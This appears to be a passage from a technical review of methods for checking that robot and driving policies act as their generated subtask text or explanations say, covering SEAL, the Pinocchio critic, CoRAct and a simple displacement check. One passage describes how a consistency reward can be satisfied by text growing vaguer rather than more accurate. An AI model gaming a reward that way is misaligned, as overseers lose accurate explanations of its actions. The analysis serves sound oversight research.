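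### Choosing among simulated attempts

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, present SEAL, which they developed at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University. They started from a version of π0 that writes its next subtask before acting. When they trained it on the smallest of their three datasets, the text was right every time on familiar tasks, and most failures came from actions that didn't carry it out. The robot might write "pick up the soup" and then grasp the cream cheese. SEAL therefore keeps the text and looks for a better action:

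1. The policy writes its next subtask.
2. It samples up to ten action sequences for that subtask. Each runs in its own copy of a simulator until the policy is ready to write again.
3. As each sequence finishes, GPT-4o receives the subtask, an image from the start of the task and images of the simulated result. It answers whether the robot has achieved the subtask.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

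On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the training data. The table gives percentage success rates for policies trained on the largest dataset, each based on at least 500 attempts.

| Test | Flat π0 | Reasoning policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
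| Objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New viewpoint and background | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of known steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |

With a new viewpoint, SEAL beat the next best policy, the flat one, by 17 points. Writing subtasks didn't help in this setting, so the gain came from choosing among attempts.

Ten attempts would help much more than this if they failed independently. If a task had four equally hard subtasks, a 25 per cent success rate would mean about 71 per cent on each subtask, and all ten attempts at a subtask would fail only about five times in a million. Since SEAL still failed more than half the time, either the attempts tend to fail together, or GPT-4o often accepts a bad one, or the text was wrong from the new viewpoint. Results on one task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, suggest that the attempts tend to fail together. Flat π0 succeeded 72 per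 cent of the time, the reasoning policy 2 per cent and SEAL 32 per cent.

SEAL can select only from the movements that the policy proposes. With the smallest training set, it did no better than the reasoning policy alone on new combinations of steps (16 per cent against 18).

### What the check costs outside a simulator

All of these tests took place in simulation, and SEAL predicted outcomes with the same simulator. Its predictions were therefore essentially exact, but that accuracy can't be assumed on a real robot. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a learned world model or a digital copy of the scene.

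*Verify2Act* (2026) shows how much verification depends on the quality of the forecast. It checks plans for moving objects by predicting where the objects will end up. With its own world model, every plan it executed was correct. With a different world model, it couldn't verify 38 per cent of the plans within its retry limit and executed them anyway. Those plans succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for plans that passed the check. Developers should compare these two success rates before trusting any verifier.

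GPT-4o also had trouble judging whether the gripper was holding an object, particularly from the wrist camera, and it did worse when objects hid one another. Newer models may judge such images better, but an inaccurate forecast would still cause errors.

SEAL took an average of 347 milliseconds per step with ten samples and 147 with one, but these averages cover all the steps of a task and don't show the wait before each subtask. A single GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. A real robot couldn't begin a subtask until one simulated attempt had finished and passed, so each subtask would start with a pause of at least 7 seconds. That might be acceptable before "pick up the soup", but it would make no sense before a phrase as short-lived as "move arm down".

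A verifier can score an action directly, which should be quicker than simulating it. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) trains a network called CoVer to score how well an action sequence fits the image and the instruction. Because the score measures fit to the instruction rather than to the policy's own text, a movement that serves the task could score well even if it contradicts the displayed phrase.

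### Rewarding consistency in a driving policy

Some of the work of checking can be done in training, before deployment. Foutter and colleagues first tested whether a policy that learns to drive better also learns to explain itself better. They compared NVIDIA's Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The sideways error of the planned path fell most reliably when the explanation had improved, but it also fell in many cases where the explanation was no better, including some where it had got worse. Rewarding good driving therefore doesn't reliably produce accurate explanations.

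Their remedy is a critic called Pinocchio, a model with four billion parameters that estimates whether five pairs are consistent:

- the camera image and the scene description;
- the scene description and the justification;
- the justification and the named manoeuvre;
- the manoeuvre and the planned path;
- the justification and the planned path.

The last pair catches a mismatch that the fourth check misses. A car could name "lane keeping" and stay in its lane while its justification describes slowing for a cyclist and its speed rises.

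To train the critic, the team collected 40,000 driving records, some with errors they had inserted on purpose, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label them. On 100 of these, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The critic then supplied part of the reward for training a driving policy:

$$r = -\mathrm{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log c_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

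ADE is the average distance between the planned path and the one an expert drove, $c_e$ is the critic's probability that pair $e$ is consistent, and the last term penalises badly formatted output. Because of the logarithm, one bad pair lowers the sum sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.5, but if one falls to 0.05, the sum drops to −3.4.

The team trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The three middle columns give the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged consistent.

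| Reward in training | All five pairs | Manoeuvre and path | Justification and path | Path error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy | 43.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to an expert's answer | 57.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 4.32 m |

The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4 and 18 per cent are percentage points, measured against the two rows above the last in the results table. But Pinocchio's path error was about 4 per cent larger than that of the policy trained for path accuracy. On American scenes, Pinocchio led the policy trained to resemble an expert by only 2.4 points. That policy also did better on the two pairs that involve the scene description, while Pinocchio was better at matching the text to the path. The main concern is that Gemini labelled the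 critic's training data and then judged the results, so a policy that learned Gemini's mistakes would get credit for them. Chance is a smaller concern with this many scenes.

Another baseline used a kind of substitution test as a reward. It rewarded the policy when replacing its text with text for a different manoeuvre greatly changed the probability of the planned path. All five pairs were consistent in 43.9 per cent of its outputs, hardly more than when only path accuracy was rewarded, so rewarding a path for depending on the text evidently doesn't ensure that the two agree.

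The team also edited 66 of the German scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist. The strictest score required text that recognised the hazard, a path that reacted to it, and a sensible link between the two. The policy trained with Pinocchio achieved this in five scenes (7.6 per cent) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6 per cent). The reported improvement is 1.6-fold, but these counts are far too small to establish a difference.

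The separate scores for path and text are more informative. The path responded properly in 31.8 per cent of scenes with Pinocchio and 15.4 per cent with Alpamayo, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But Pinocchio's text responded properly in only 18.2 per cent. In at least nine of the 66 scenes, the policy planned suitable steering or braking that its text did not fully account for. The paths were planned for recorded scenes, so the scores don't measure how the car would have behaved once its own movements changed its view.

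### Changing the words to fit the action

Pinocchio's reward rises when the policy changes either its path or its text to make the two agree. The text can become more consistent with the path by becoming less specific, since Gemini's labelling instructions count a justification as consistent when it is too vague to make a definite claim about movement. Foutter and colleagues don't report whether their policy's text grew vaguer. A developer who uses such a reward should count how often the text names a particular movement before and after training.

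*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) changes only the words. Its policy pushes blocks around a table and writes subtasks such as "move the green circle near to the green star". A separate network scores how well the subtask matches the movement in several sampled pairs, and the model that writes the subtasks is then trained to prefer the text from the best pair over the text from the worst. The movements stayed about as close to the demonstrations as with ordinary supervised training, but the wording moved further from what people had written, with a word-overlap score of 0.30 instead of 0.41. The paper doesn't measure whether people found the new subtasks a better guide to the robot's behaviour.

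### Comparing the phrase with the displacement

"Pick up the soup" is hard to check because the right movement depends on where the soup is. "Move arm left" names a direction, and the robot already measures its own position, so a few lines of arithmetic can replace both the simulator and the verifier. The program takes the arm's displacement $d$ over a short window and finds its angle $\theta$ from the stated direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

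$$\cos\theta = \frac{d \cdot u}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

In this invented example, the phrase is "move arm left". The developer accepts angles up to 45 degrees and ignores displacements below 0.5 cm.

| Movement | Forward | Left | Up | Angle from left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 cm | 2.4 cm | −0.3 cm | 14° | agrees |
| B | 2.6 cm | 0.9 cm | −0.4 cm | 71° | disagrees |
| C | 0.1 cm | −0.1 cm | 0 cm | 135° | too small to judge |

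For movement B, the dot product is 0.9 and the displacement is 2.78 cm long, so the cosine is 0.32 and the angle is 71 degrees. The arm moved slightly left, but a person who read the phrase would have expected a different movement. Movement C would count as a glaring contradiction if the program ignored the movement's size.

A developer could also run the labeller on the displacement and compare its phrase with the stated one, as when measuring the agreement rate, but the result would jump whenever a small sideways movement crossed a labelling threshold, whereas the angle changes smoothly. Phrases that combine directions need a test for each named axis, and phrases about rotation or the gripper need a test of the change in rotation or gripper opening instead.

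The program can run this check before the arm moves by adding up the commanded steps. If the policy can sample several movements, the robot can execute one that agrees with the phrase. This would be SEAL's procedure without the 7-second query. Most of the added time would go to sampling, which took SEAL 184 milliseconds per step for ten candidates. Checking the measured displacement after the movement can also reveal that something is blocking the arm.

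### Training on stated movements

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, use a numerical version of this comparison as a training reward in CoRAct. Their policy outputs the intended change in position and rotation, the gripper state, and the point in the camera image that the gripper should reach. Another part of the network turns random noise into a movement. CoRAct leaves that part unchanged and trains a small network to choose better starting noise. For each example, it generates eight movements and favours those closest to the stated one. A second reward uses a predicted image to check whether the gripper would reach the stated point.

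For single movements, the two rewards reduced the average difference between stated and generated position from 0.40 to 0.17 cm and raised gripper agreement from 69.8 to 91.8 per cent. Task success rose much less, from 47.5 to 51.8 per cent on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5 to 75.5 per cent on another. With roughly 500 attempts per figure, either gain could be due to chance, so the evidence that closer agreement helps the robot finish tasks is weak.

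The text in these training examples came from labels that a program computed from the demonstrated movement. A movement could therefore earn a high reward by imitating the demonstration, even if the policy ignored the text. A smaller experiment tested the text's influence more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, corrected the stated movement during two difficult tasks. Without CoRAct's rewards, corrections raised success from 24 to 52 per cent on one task and from 22 to 40 per cent on the other. With the rewards, corrected runs reached 66 and 52 per cent. The text must have influenced the movement, and the rewards probably made the policy follow it more closely.

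CoRAct's text is only partly readable, because a supervisor has to interpret distances and angles. On the real robot, the text described each joint's movement, which is even harder to picture. Nobody seems to have published the same training with phrases such as "move arm left".

### What the comparison misses

Suppose the robot has to pick up the soup, and the soup and the cream cheese are both to its left. The arm moves left and the gripper closes, so every phrase is accurate and the displacement agrees with the phrase, but the robot picks up the cream cheese. SEAL's verifier could catch this error because the subtask specifies the soup and the simulated image shows what the gripper is holding. A robot could use both checks, running the displacement check at every step and the slower verifier only before a grasp or release. Neither check is likely to detect a lid that lands a few millimetres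 off centre.

The displacement check, like the agreement rate, can't show whether the movement depends on the phrase. Training for agreement can make it harder to notice that the policy ignores the phrase, because it removes the mismatches that would make a developer suspicious. The developer should repeat the substitution test afterward.

Choosing among sampled movements gives the phrase some influence, even over an action stage that ignores it, because the phrase decides which candidate the robot executes. However, the check can only accept or reject the movements it is given. If an operator types "move arm left" to avoid a glass and all ten candidates go forward, the check can reject them all, but it can't produce a movement to the left. The program should then stop the arm and show the operator that no candidate matched, since executing the least bad one could send the gripper into the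 glass.
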